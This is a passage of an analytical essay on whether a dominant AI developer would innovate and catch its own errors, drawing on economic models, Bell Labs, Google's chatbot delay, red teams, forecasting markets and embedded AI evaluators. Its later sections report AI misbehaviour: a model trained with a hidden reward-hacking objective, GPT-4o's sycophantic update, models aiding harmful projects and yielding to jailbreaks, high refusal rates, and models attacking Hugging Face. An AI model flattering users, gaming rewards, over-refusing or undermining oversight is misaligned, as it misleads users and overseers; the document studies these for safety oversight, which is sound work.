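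This reply to Arrow depends on a real threat of entry. Let q be the chance that somebody else launches the product if the monopolist does not. The monopolist's gain from launching it is

100 − [60(1 − q) + 30q] = 40 + 30q

If development costs 50, it proceeds only if q is above one third. For a dominant developer, q is close to zero and the gain falls back to 40. An internal rival does not raise q, because that team cannot launch anything without the owner's consent. Arrow likewise defined monopoly by barriers to entry, and regarded a temporary monopoly that newcomers could challenge with their own inventions as closer to competition.

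Even a monopolist facing a real threat may patent a product and never launch it. Suppose that 5 of the 50 pays for research and a patent, and the other 45 pays for the launch. Patenting and launching the product gains the monopolist 70 − 50 = 20. Patenting it and leaving it unused keeps the profit at 60 instead of 30, for a gain of 30 − 5 = 25. Gilbert and Newbery recognised that, by their argument, a monopolist could hold such unused patents.

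Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that Gilbert and Newbery's result assumes nobody can sell a patent afterwards. If companies can trade patents, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race. A dominant developer could then buy inventions from outsiders, but it would often be the only serious buyer and could pay little for them. A leader that is sure of winning also has little reason to hurry. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* notes that in models like Gilbert and Newbery's, a company with a very small lead can behave like a monopolist and still beat its rival to the patent.

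*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) measured these opposing incentives among hard disk manufacturers from 1981 to 1998, when newcomers tended to adopt new kinds of drive before established companies did. The study fitted a model of when companies chose to enter, innovate or leave, then used it to estimate how they would have behaved without particular incentives. Established companies could innovate at lower cost than newcomers and had strong reasons to do so first, but they were still reluctant. The wish to protect sales of their existing drives explained at least 57% of the innovation gap between the two groups.

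The exact figure depends on the model, and Igami's 2013 draft put it at 51%. Even so, the estimate suggests that the replacement effect can outweigh a real threat of entry. These companies had many competitors, and a monopolist would have had even less reason to replace its products.

### Schumpeter's case for large profits

The economist Joseph Schumpeter had argued in the 1940s that too much competition could discourage research. Suppose a product costs 50 to develop and would earn 100 if nobody could copy it for several years, but only 30 if competitors copied it at once. If copying is immediate, nobody will develop it. Schumpeter added that large profits let a company pay for research that lenders might refuse to support. Arrow partly agreed. He thought a corporation with many projects, each small compared with its revenue, could insure itself, though imperfectly.

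Schumpeter was concerned with the profit a company earns after it innovates, and Arrow with the profit it would earn without innovating. Both can be right, because the incentive to innovate is greatest in a market where companies that innovate earn a lot and those that don't earn little. A dominant developer can expect a large profit from a new product, but it also earns a large profit without one.

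*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines the two arguments. In its model, two companies in an industry are either level or one step apart. Some invented figures illustrate the effect of fiercer price competition.

| Situation | Gain under mild competition | Gain under fierce competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level companies, one moves ahead | 60 − 20 = 40 | 55 − 5 = 50 |
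| A company that is behind catches up | 20 − 0 = 20 | 5 − 0 = 5 |

Fierce competition gives companies with equal technology more reason to innovate, because they make so little profit while they remain equal. It gives a company that is behind less reason to catch up, because catching up would only bring it into a price war. The leading company does not innovate at all in this model, because its competitor would automatically copy its previous technology and remain one step behind.

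More competition raises innovation when competition is weak, because the companies in an industry are then equally advanced most of the time. When competition is already fierce, one company is behind most of the time, and more competition lowers innovation. A graph of innovation against competition therefore looks like an upside-down U.

The data covered 311 companies in 17 British industries from 1973 to 1994. Aghion and colleagues measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how small profit margins were. Innovation can itself change margins, so they also used privatisations, European trade reforms and decisions by the British competition authority, which had changed competition in different industries at different times. They still found an inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation.

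Their fitted curve peaks at a margin of about 5%, close to the median industry. Predicted patenting is about 64% of its peak level at a margin of 10%, and about 56% at a margin of zero. The industries in the sample had margins of up to roughly 13%, and none was a monopoly safe from entry, so the curve cannot be used to predict how much a dominant AI developer would innovate.

*Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) reviews later studies, which have given mixed results. Researchers found an inverted-U relation between competition and innovation in data from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France. Hashmi (2013) found a negative relation in the United States, and suggested that competitors there might be further apart in technology than those in Britain. A study of Spanish companies found a positive relation, possibly because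 companies that were behind innovated to avoid closing. Kang (2020) found that members of illegal American cartels innovated more while the cartels operated, apparently because they had more money for research.

Griffith and Van Reenen think that the inverted U has held up reasonably well, and that the relation between competition and innovation is positive more often than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper, so their assessment is not independent. Igami and Uetake (2016) found a different shape in the hard disk industry, where innovation rose with competition and then levelled off. Their simulations suggested blocking mergers once five or fewer companies remained.

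### The Bell System

The Bell System is probably the best test of what a monopolist with a great laboratory will do. For much of the twentieth century it ran most of the American telephone network. Its parent company, AT&T, owned local telephone companies, a long-distance service and the equipment maker Western Electric. AT&T and Western Electric jointly owned the research centre Bell Labs.

Bell Labs is the strongest evidence for Schumpeter's view. It employed 6,000 people in 1950, and its researchers invented the transistor and the solar cell, founded information theory and wrote the Unix operating system. Their work has won nine Nobel Prizes. Regulators allowed Bell a steady return on its investments, so it could pay for basic science without knowing which part would be useful.

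Bell was less consistent at using what it invented. In 1934 a federal investigation found that it owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225. In the same year Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, built an answering machine. AT&T's managers kept it secret because they expected people to call less if somebody might record the conversation. An internal rival is supposed to produce inventions like Hickman's, but AT&T preferred to protect its existing business.

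The US government sued Bell in 1949 for shutting competitors out of the equipment market. A 1956 settlement kept the company intact but made it license all 7,820 of its existing patents without charge and barred it from industries other than telecommunications. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the settlement's effect by comparing how often other companies' patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited similar patents that Bell did not own.

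Citations to Bell's patents rose by 17% over the first five years. They rose by 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, but by about 6% among large, old companies. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) reproduces a chart from the published study in which the two groups of patents move together before 1956, which makes the comparison more convincing. They converge again around 1960, roughly when many of Bell's patents expired. Citations show that people built on an invention, but they don't measure the value of what those people invented.

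The increase occurred only outside telecommunications (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020). Telephone equipment makers could now use Bell's inventions, but Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other companies' telephones. A dominant AI developer that published its methods might therefore help drug companies and manufacturers a great deal without creating competition for its main product, because no other company could reach its customers.

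The government sued again in 1974, and on 1 January 1984 it separated the local telephone companies from the rest of Bell. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares technologies in which Bell had been active with closely related ones in which it had not. The two groups followed similar trends until the break-up was announced in 1982.

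| Outcome after the announcement | Estimated change |
| --- | --- |
| All patents by American inventors in Bell's fields | +19% |
| The same, leaving out Bell and its successors | +21% |
| Patents by Bell and its successors | −24% |
| Bell patents among the most cited tenth in their field | +37% |
| Narrow lines of research with at least one patent in a year | +7% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 7% to 31%. The last figure measures variety. The number of active lines of research grew, whereas new companies would mostly have patented in the same areas if Bell Labs had already been trying every promising approach. About half of the additional patents came from companies that had already patented in the same field, so many of the people with ideas were already in the field before 1984 but lacked customers.

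Watzinger and Schnitzer take the rise in Bell's most cited patents as a sign that Arrow's effect had been holding the company back. Ian Ross, the president of Bell Labs, estimated in 1989 that its ideas were becoming products about 30% faster than before. But the estimates for Bell are less reliable than the others, because they are based on comparing it with a weighted mixture of other companies. IBM made up 49% of that mixture in the count of all patents. The government had dropped its case against IBM on the same day it announced Bell's break-up, which could have changed how much IBM patented.

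More patents don't necessarily mean more innovation, because companies facing competitors have more reason to protect their inventions. But research spending by other telecommunications companies also rose, from about 4% of sales to about 6%. Rapid changes in computing during the same years could explain some of the increase in patents, but leaving out software and data patents reduced the estimate only to 16%. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar rise of 15% in oil technology after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, though these are still only two cases.

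The 1984 break-up also made two changes at once, bringing in more inventors and giving equipment makers independent customers. Western Electric's share of the local companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. A second laboratory inside the old Bell System might have made research more varied, but it would have had the same customer as the first.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

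Google also developed a product that could threaten its main business, and did not launch it until another company had launched a similar one. In January 2020 its researchers described a chatbot called Meena, but Google withheld a demonstration, citing unsolved problems with safety and bias. When it announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, it warned that such models could repeat prejudices, hateful speech and false information. From August 2022 people could register to try LaMDA, but only in a few restricted demonstrations. According to a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report, two engineers behind this work, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for a wider release. They left in 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character.AI.

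OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, CNBC reported on a staff meeting at which Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that a mistake would harm Google's reputation more than a start-up's, so Google had to move more cautiously. That month, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and began opening it to the public on 21 March. In May 2024, it started placing AI-written answers above the ordinary search results for everyone in the United States.

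Arrow's effect is a plausible part of the explanation. Google earned about $162 billion from search and related services in 2022, more than half of its parent company's revenue. A chatbot that answers a question fully gives people less reason to click on an advertisement. But Google also had good reasons to worry about accuracy. In November 2022, Meta withdrew a scientific language model three days after releasing it because it wrote convincing nonsense. Google's first advertisement for Bard contained an error about a telescope, and its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

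Public evidence does not show how much each motive mattered. But the accuracy problems were much the same in February 2023 as in November, and the main change was that a competitor had launched. In the earlier formula, q had gone from a guess to 1. Revenue from search and related services grew to about $198 billion in 2024, so Google's managers may also have overestimated what they stood to lose. They could hardly have learned this without selling the new product, and without ChatGPT they might have waited much longer to try.

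### How fast developers replace their models now

Today's leading AI developers can't count on an old model to stay profitable. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks weekly sales of each model version on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text. A typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year, although its abilities had not changed. Competitors' newer versions took about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own later versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how close a substitute customers consider them to be.

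These figures support Gilbert and Newbery's reply to Arrow wherever competition exists, because a developer that refuses to replace its model will lose most of the model's share anyway. But a dominant developer would lose sales mainly to its own later versions, and it would choose when to release them.

Frontier versions lose market share faster on OpenRouter than they would among large companies with long contracts. Zhang and colleagues found that these versions lost half their share of programming in nine weeks but lost no share of translation. Even when versions lost share, sales on the marketplace grew so fast that the typical frontier version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than before.

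Developers also release models more often than they used to. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counted flagship releases by seven developers and found an average gap of 38 days in 2023 and 14 days in 2025. The count comes from a personal blog and depends on which models Segreto considered flagships.

It is harder to show that developers release models in response to one another. Zhang and colleagues found that rivals comparable to a given model appear almost continuously. If releases fell at random with an average gap of 14 days, half would come within about ten days of the previous one, so a short gap can easily be chance. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Z.ai cannot have built its model in that week, but it may have chosen the release date in response.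 A dominant developer would have no rival releases to respond to, so it could replace its models more slowly.

Slower replacement could be an advantage if new models are dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the move takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises their joint payoff lengthens the move to 69 months and lowers the chance to about 4%. A dominant developer would choose something like the common rule, because it would have no race to win and would bear all of its own loss.

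Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, then set the strength of competition so that the model would reproduce the race. The other figures follow from those assumptions and are illustrations, not forecasts. The payoff also leaves out customers, who would wait more than four extra years for any benefits from the AI.

### Developers that do not aim for profit

Arrow's monopolist holds back because it counts only its own profit. A state project, or a company with a charitable mission, might also count what users gain. Suppose the new product adds 40 to the developer's income and is worth a further 25 to users. If the developer values each dollar of users' benefit at s dollars, it proceeds when

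40 + 25s > 50

or when s is above 0.4. Arrow thought that ideal funding for invention would have to come partly from governments or other bodies "not governed by profit-and-loss criteria".

Such a developer would still have something to lose from replacing its product. Its managers may have built their careers on the current system, told ministers or donors that it was the right one, and trained a large staff to run it. If they count this loss as 12, a developer with s = 1 still proceeds, because 65 − 12 = 53 is more than 50, but it does not proceed if they count the loss as 20. These losses do not appear in accounts, so they are harder for an outsider to notice than lost profit.

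Military purchasing provides some evidence. In a comment published with Arrow's paper, Charles Hitch of the RAND Corporation compared two ways of buying aircraft. Before the Second World War, American companies built prototypes with their own money and the Army tested them against each other. By about 1960 the Air Force usually chose a winner from drawings, paid that company's costs and had no alternative supplier afterwards. Hitch thought that companies had become too optimistic in their proposals, and that the Air Force had to supervise the winner closely because competition had stopped. The Air Force wanted good aircraft and did not need to profit from them, but it still struggled to get the best from a single supplier.

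A developer with a mission can also give better reasons for delay. If a safety-minded developer shelves a cheaper design from its second team, it may have found a real danger, or its managers may be protecting the model they chose. The announcement would be the same in either case. Google gave safety reasons for holding back its chatbots in 2020 and 2021, and people could begin to judge those reasons once ChatGPT had millions of users. People could not judge a dominant developer's reasons this way unless it launched the product itself.

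## Finding errors from inside: red teams, reviewers and forecasting markets

A developer that holds back a product for safety reasons may be right, but somebody has to check whether the danger is real. Rivals do some of this checking for one another because they profit from it. A dominant developer would have to pay for it. It could set up a red team, a group of people or systems assigned to attack a plan, product or model to find its faults. It could also bring in outside reviewers, or let employees bet on whether a project will succeed.

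For a company to correct an error, someone has to notice it, report it and convince managers, who then have to change the decision. Suppose that staff notice 90% of serious flaws, report half of those, convince managters in 60% of the cases they report, and see the decision change in 40% of the cases where managers agree. The company then corrects 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 11%, of its serious flaws. Noticing every flaw would raise that figure only to 12%, while doubling how often managers act when they agree would raise it to 22%. A company that ignores its red team's findings would therefore gain little from enlarging the team.

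### Assigned critics and real dissenters

A company can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a plan, whether or not they disagree with it. This makes it easier to speak up, because nobody can call the critic disloyal for doing their job.

In 1990 the management scholar Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments on devil's advocacy. The participants, often business students, typically worked on a company case or a forecasting problem using an expert's report. Some saw only the report, some also saw a critique of it, and others saw a full counterplan based on opposite assumptions, a method called dialectical inquiry. Schwenk found that people who saw the critique did better than those who saw only the report. The counterplan had no clear advantage over the report alone.

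Groups can dislike assigned criticism even when it helps them. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, groups of MBA students made better recommendations when they used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry than when they sought consensus. But the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more willing to keep working together. A manager who can dismiss the critic will be tempted to do so for the sake of harmony.

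In work published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. One member of a discussion group argued for a minority view. In some groups, that member seemed to believe it. In others, the researchers openly asked the member to play devil's advocate, and the group either knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned view, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or did not know what the advocate thought. Groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of devil's advocate. In a companion experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for what they already believed.

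Assigning the role weakened the criticism even when everyone knew the advocate meant it. This may be because a person who keeps disagreeing without being told to is taking a risk, which others see as a sign of conviction. The evidence is limited because the discussions were short, nobody had spent years on the plan under attack, and having more ideas does not ensure the right decision. Still, the two lines of research together suggest that assigned criticism is better than none but less effective than real disagreement.

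A dominant developer can employ real dissenters, but it has to hire people who think it is wrong and then keep them. If it runs several research teams on different premises, it can find dissenters on the team working on the unpopular premise. Its members have seen different experiments and would be embarrassed to abandon a view they had defended for years. Engineers at a rival company disagree without anyone having to arrange it, because their jobs depend on a different design.

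### The engineers who doubted Columbia

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows how an organisation can see an error and still fail to correct it. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day. Some asked for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but the flight managers did not pursue the requests. Foam had hit shuttles many times before without causing a disaster, and the managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

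The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that the engineers had been put in the position of proving that the shuttle was unsafe, when normally the people who want to fly have to prove that it is safe. The engineers could not get the pictures they needed as proof without already having proof. One engineer wrote an email objecting to the decision but did not send it. Some of NASA's safety staff attended the meetings but said little, and their organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its money. The board thought that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if managers had understood the damage early in the flight.

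The board recommended an independent technical authority. Engineers outside the shuttle programme would be in charge of the technical requirements, and only they could grant exceptions. NASA headquarters would fund them directly, and they would not be responsible for schedules or costs. The board also praised the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, where leaders ask for minority opinions and, if there are none, must examine the case critically themselves.

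A dominant AI developer could give its safety engineers a separate budget and require the flagship team to show that a model is safe before release. These changes would make it less risky for the engineers to report a flaw and easier for them to convince managers, because doubts about safety would count against release. The engineers would then be independent of the flagship team, but both would still answer to the same owner.

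Internal reviewers can identify a risk and still be overruled, as happened at NASA in 2006. Its chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery before NASA had fixed a remaining problem with the fuel tank's foam. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections but overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, but that does not settle who was right about the risk. The objections were on record and Griffin had to defend his decision in public, whereas a private owner who overruled a safety team might never have to explain why.

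### Betting on the company's own plans

Employees who would not contradict a manager in a meeting may be willing to bet against the manager's plan. A forecasting market lets them trade contracts that pay out if a certain event happens. For example, a contract that pays $1 if a model is ready by 1 June might trade at 30 cents. An engineer who thinks the chance is 50% expects to gain 20 cents by buying, and one who thinks it is 10% expects to gain 20 cents by selling. Their trades move the price until nobody sees much profit left, so the price is roughly the traders' shared estimate of the probability. It is rough because few people may be trading, and those with the most money or confidence have the most influence.

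The economists Kay-Yut Chen and Charles Plott set up such markets at the computer company Hewlett-Packard in the late 1990s, and described them in a 2002 paper. They divided the possible sales of a product into intervals and issued a contract for each, which paid out if sales fell inside it. Small groups of employees from different parts of the business traded at lunchtime and in the evening. The prices give a whole forecast. For example, if the contracts for intervals centred on 10,000, 12,000, 14,000 and 16,000 printers trade at 10, 30, 40 and 20 cents, expected sales are

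(0.1 × 10,000) + (0.3 × 12,000) + (0.4 × 14,000) + (0.2 × 16,000) = 13,400

Hewlett-Packard had official forecasts for eight of the events, and the market came closer to actual sales in six of them. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if the two methods were equally good, the market would still come closer in six or more about 14% of the time.

Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz published a much larger study in 2015, using markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed basic materials company. These markets had few traders and small rewards, and some traders worked on the projects they were betting on. Even so, the markets' forecasts beat those of the companies' experts, with up to 25% lower mean squared error. Since this measure squares each error, a 25% reduction means a typical error shrank by about 13%.

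Google's traders overpriced outcomes that would be good for the company, although this optimistic bias shrank as they gained experience and the less skilled traders dropped out. An earlier paper by Cowgill, Zitzewitz and Justin Wolfers found that the optimism was stronger among new employees and after Google's share price had risen. People who sat near one another also traded alike, which is a sign of correlated errors. When several judges make the same mistakes, their agreement proves little. A market averages out mistakes that differ from person to person but keeps those that the whole company shares. Outsiders could have made money by betting against the optimists, but only employees could trade.

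Companies have often dropped these markets even when the forecasts were good. Google closed its first one, and employees started another in 2020. Running a market takes staff time, and contracts on sales can raise legal questions about gambling and inside information. The economist Robin Hanson, who has promoted such markets for decades, thinks managers also find them embarrassing. A manager may want to tell a team it will meet a deadline, and later say nobody could have foreseen the delay. Both are harder when the market has put the chance of meeting the deadline at 20%, so if Hanson is right, managers have the most reason to close a market when its forecasts are accurate.

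Traders in a forecasting market can also lose money when headquarters acts on their warnings. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a serious fault appears in the month after a model's release, and the price rises to 60 cents. Headquarters responds by delaying the release and fixing the fault. The contract then pays nothing, and the traders who bought it lose their money. Headquarters could refund all trades whenever it changes its plans, but then traders would make money only when it ignored their warnings.

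A forecasting market also cannot settle a bet on something that never happens. Employees can bet on whether the flagship model will be late or fail a test, but they cannot sensibly bet on whether a shelved design would have been better, because the contract would never pay out unless somebody built the design. Google's employees could have traded contracts on what other companies would launch, but employees at a dominant developer would have few such launches to bet on.

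### Looking for a planted objective

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic showed that insiders can have a large advantage in finding errors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a goal without disclosing it, then asked other researchers to find what was wrong with the model.

Developers often train models with a reward model, a second program that scores their answers. The researchers gave their model documents describing 52 invented faults in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these faults, and it also began exploiting others described only in the documents. Its hidden objective was to do whatever a reward model would score highly, whether or not the user wanted it. For example, it might add chocolate to a dish that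 didn't call for any.

Four teams had up to three days to investigate the model. They knew it had a worrying objective but not what it was. Three teams could examine the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. All three found the objective by searching the training data, probing the model in conversation, and using tools that link patterns inside the model to recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, and did not find it.

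Only one team had restricted access, so its failure may have been partly due to bad luck or lack of skill. But the result makes sense, because searching the training data could lead straight to documents about chocolate and reward models. Rival companies normally face the same restriction as that team. They can buy access to a competitor's model but cannot inspect its weights or training data. A dominant developer's own auditors would therefore see some errors that no rival could.

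The game was also easier than real auditing in important ways. The teams knew there was something to find, the designers could confirm the right answer, and nobody lost a product or a bonus when a team succeeded. Real auditors must also convince managers who hoped there was no problem. AI agents can now carry out some audits of this kind, so a developer could run many more of them.

### Testers who thought a model seemed off

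OpenAI had that difficulty a month after Anthropic published its experiment. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, but none of the release tests measured it. The managers gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague concern and released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

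OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. People often like flattery at first, so the training signal and the trial with users could both be wrong in the same way. Their favourable results looked like independent evidence but may have had a single cause.

In this case testers noticed the error, though not clearly, and reported it, but they did not convince the people deciding on the release. OpenAI afterwards promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its test scores were good. A dominant developer could adopt the same rule. Ordinary users, rather than a competing company, exposed the flattery, and a dominant developer would have the same users to catch what it missed.

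Rivals may still have affected how fast OpenAI acted, since a subscriber who disliked the new ChatGPT could switch to Claude or Gemini right away. OpenAI did not mention this as a motive in its account, and embarrassment alone might have been enough to make it act quickly. Having the previous version ready to restore also helped. A developer that had built many other products on a flawed model would find withdrawing it much more expensive, and might wait longer if its customers had nowhere else to go.

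### When two rivals tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could see how the models behaved without them.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they were less resistant to some jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) than OpenAI's own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

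In Anthropic's tests, which put models into long simulated conversations with difficult choices, o3 behaved at least as well as Claude in most respects. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more readily helped simulated users with harmful projects, such as making drugs or planning attacks. Most models from both companies, though not o3, sometimes flattered users or went along with their delusions.

The exercise gave each company tests that the other had designed. Anthropic argued, according to VentureBeat, that there are too many useful ways to build such scenarios for any single research team to try them all. The results also let each company compare its models with the other's. Anthropic might think a refusal rate of 70% is necessary for accuracy until it sees how a competitor handles the same questions.

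A dominant developer could ask a second internal team to write tests without seeing the first team's. This would recover some of the benefit of competition if the two teams had different training and did not work from the same list of concerns. The developer still could not compare its model with one that someone else had built by other methods.

Cooperation between the rivals was voluntary and limited. Neither could inspect the other's weights or training data. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing. It is also hard to identify a decision that the exercise changed. OpenAI noted that GPT-5, released that month, was better in several of the areas tested, but most of the work on GPT-5 must have come before the results.

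### Outside assessors with inside access

In 2026, developers began to give outsiders some of the access that the successful teams had in the auditing game. Testers had usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm during training or while only the company's staff are using it. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, cites an incident that year in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The problem arose well before there was a final version to test.

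On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety. The company hopes evaluators will come to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. Сизов's Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), adds that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

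OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors, each with a defined task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control of them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce notes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

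The terms differ in ways that affect what the public will learn.

| Assessor and company | Access | Limits on publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | No veto. Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say whether it thinks this was justified |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, with their raw reasoning and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI has not released |
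| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo Research also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before it publishes anything based on conversations with employees, unless it can establish the point independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this condition, along with Apollo's right to say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The rule protects staff from having casual remarks published, but it gives the company some control over whether a worried engineer's account becomes public. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive Transluce's full findings, including those the public cannot see, so they could change a decision even when nobody outside can check them.

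In May, METR (2026) reviewed a part of Anthropic's risk report on the danger of a model automating research. It expected Anthropic to update the public version of the report, and promised a further review if unexpected changes affected its opinion. An outsider could therefore comment publicly on Anthropic's safety argument while the company was still revising it. The weakness of such arrangements is that it is easier for a company to revise a document than to stop a product.

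In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR could read a private version of the report, whose central estimate was just below two. One of the report's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". Anthropic's employees could have made the same point, but they had less reason to publish it.

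METR then spent August to October examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Most of its team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before late 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this evidence could help other AI developers speed up, but without it outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

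A dominant developer would have less need to cite competition as a reason for redacting assessors' reports, since by definition no rival could use the information to catch up soon. It could therefore let assessors publish much more. But it would still have secrets to protect from criminals and foreign governments, and its managers would still dislike criticism. Readers would be unable to tell whether a redaction protected a secret or hid criticism.

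### Whether assessors need more than one developer

Critics of these arrangements doubt that the assessors are independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic could not take back. METR has disclosed the ties. It has some financial independence, since it takes no payment from Anthropic for this work and no donations from AI companies or their employees, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because although Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, a bank cannot remove its examiners.

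Having several developers gives assessors some bargaining power. If Anthropic withdrew METR's access, METR could continue its work at OpenAI and tell everybody what had happened. If there were one dominant developer, it could end METR's work altogether by withdrawing access, unless a law guaranteed that access. METR might then soften its conclusions to avoid offending the developer, even if nobody asked it to.

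Competition also helped bring about these arrangements. Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give evaluators employee-level access, in response to Anthropic's pledge to do so. OpenAI's actual terms were narrower, and critics could compare them with both companies' promises. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. If there were only one developer, critics could still ask for better terms, but they could not point to a similar company that had already granted them.

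A developer might also buy the organizations that check its models. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused. There is no suggestion that OpenAI wanted to silence Goodfire, whose work on the internal workings of AI models would be useful to any developer. But a dominant developer could make such offers to every group able to assess its models, and would have no rival bidders.

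Assessors may still need money from developers. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also noted that there was no settled way to fund such work and no common standard for access and reporting. Even well-funded assessors with excellent access can achieve little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may have little effect if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions.

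### Haste and the time to check

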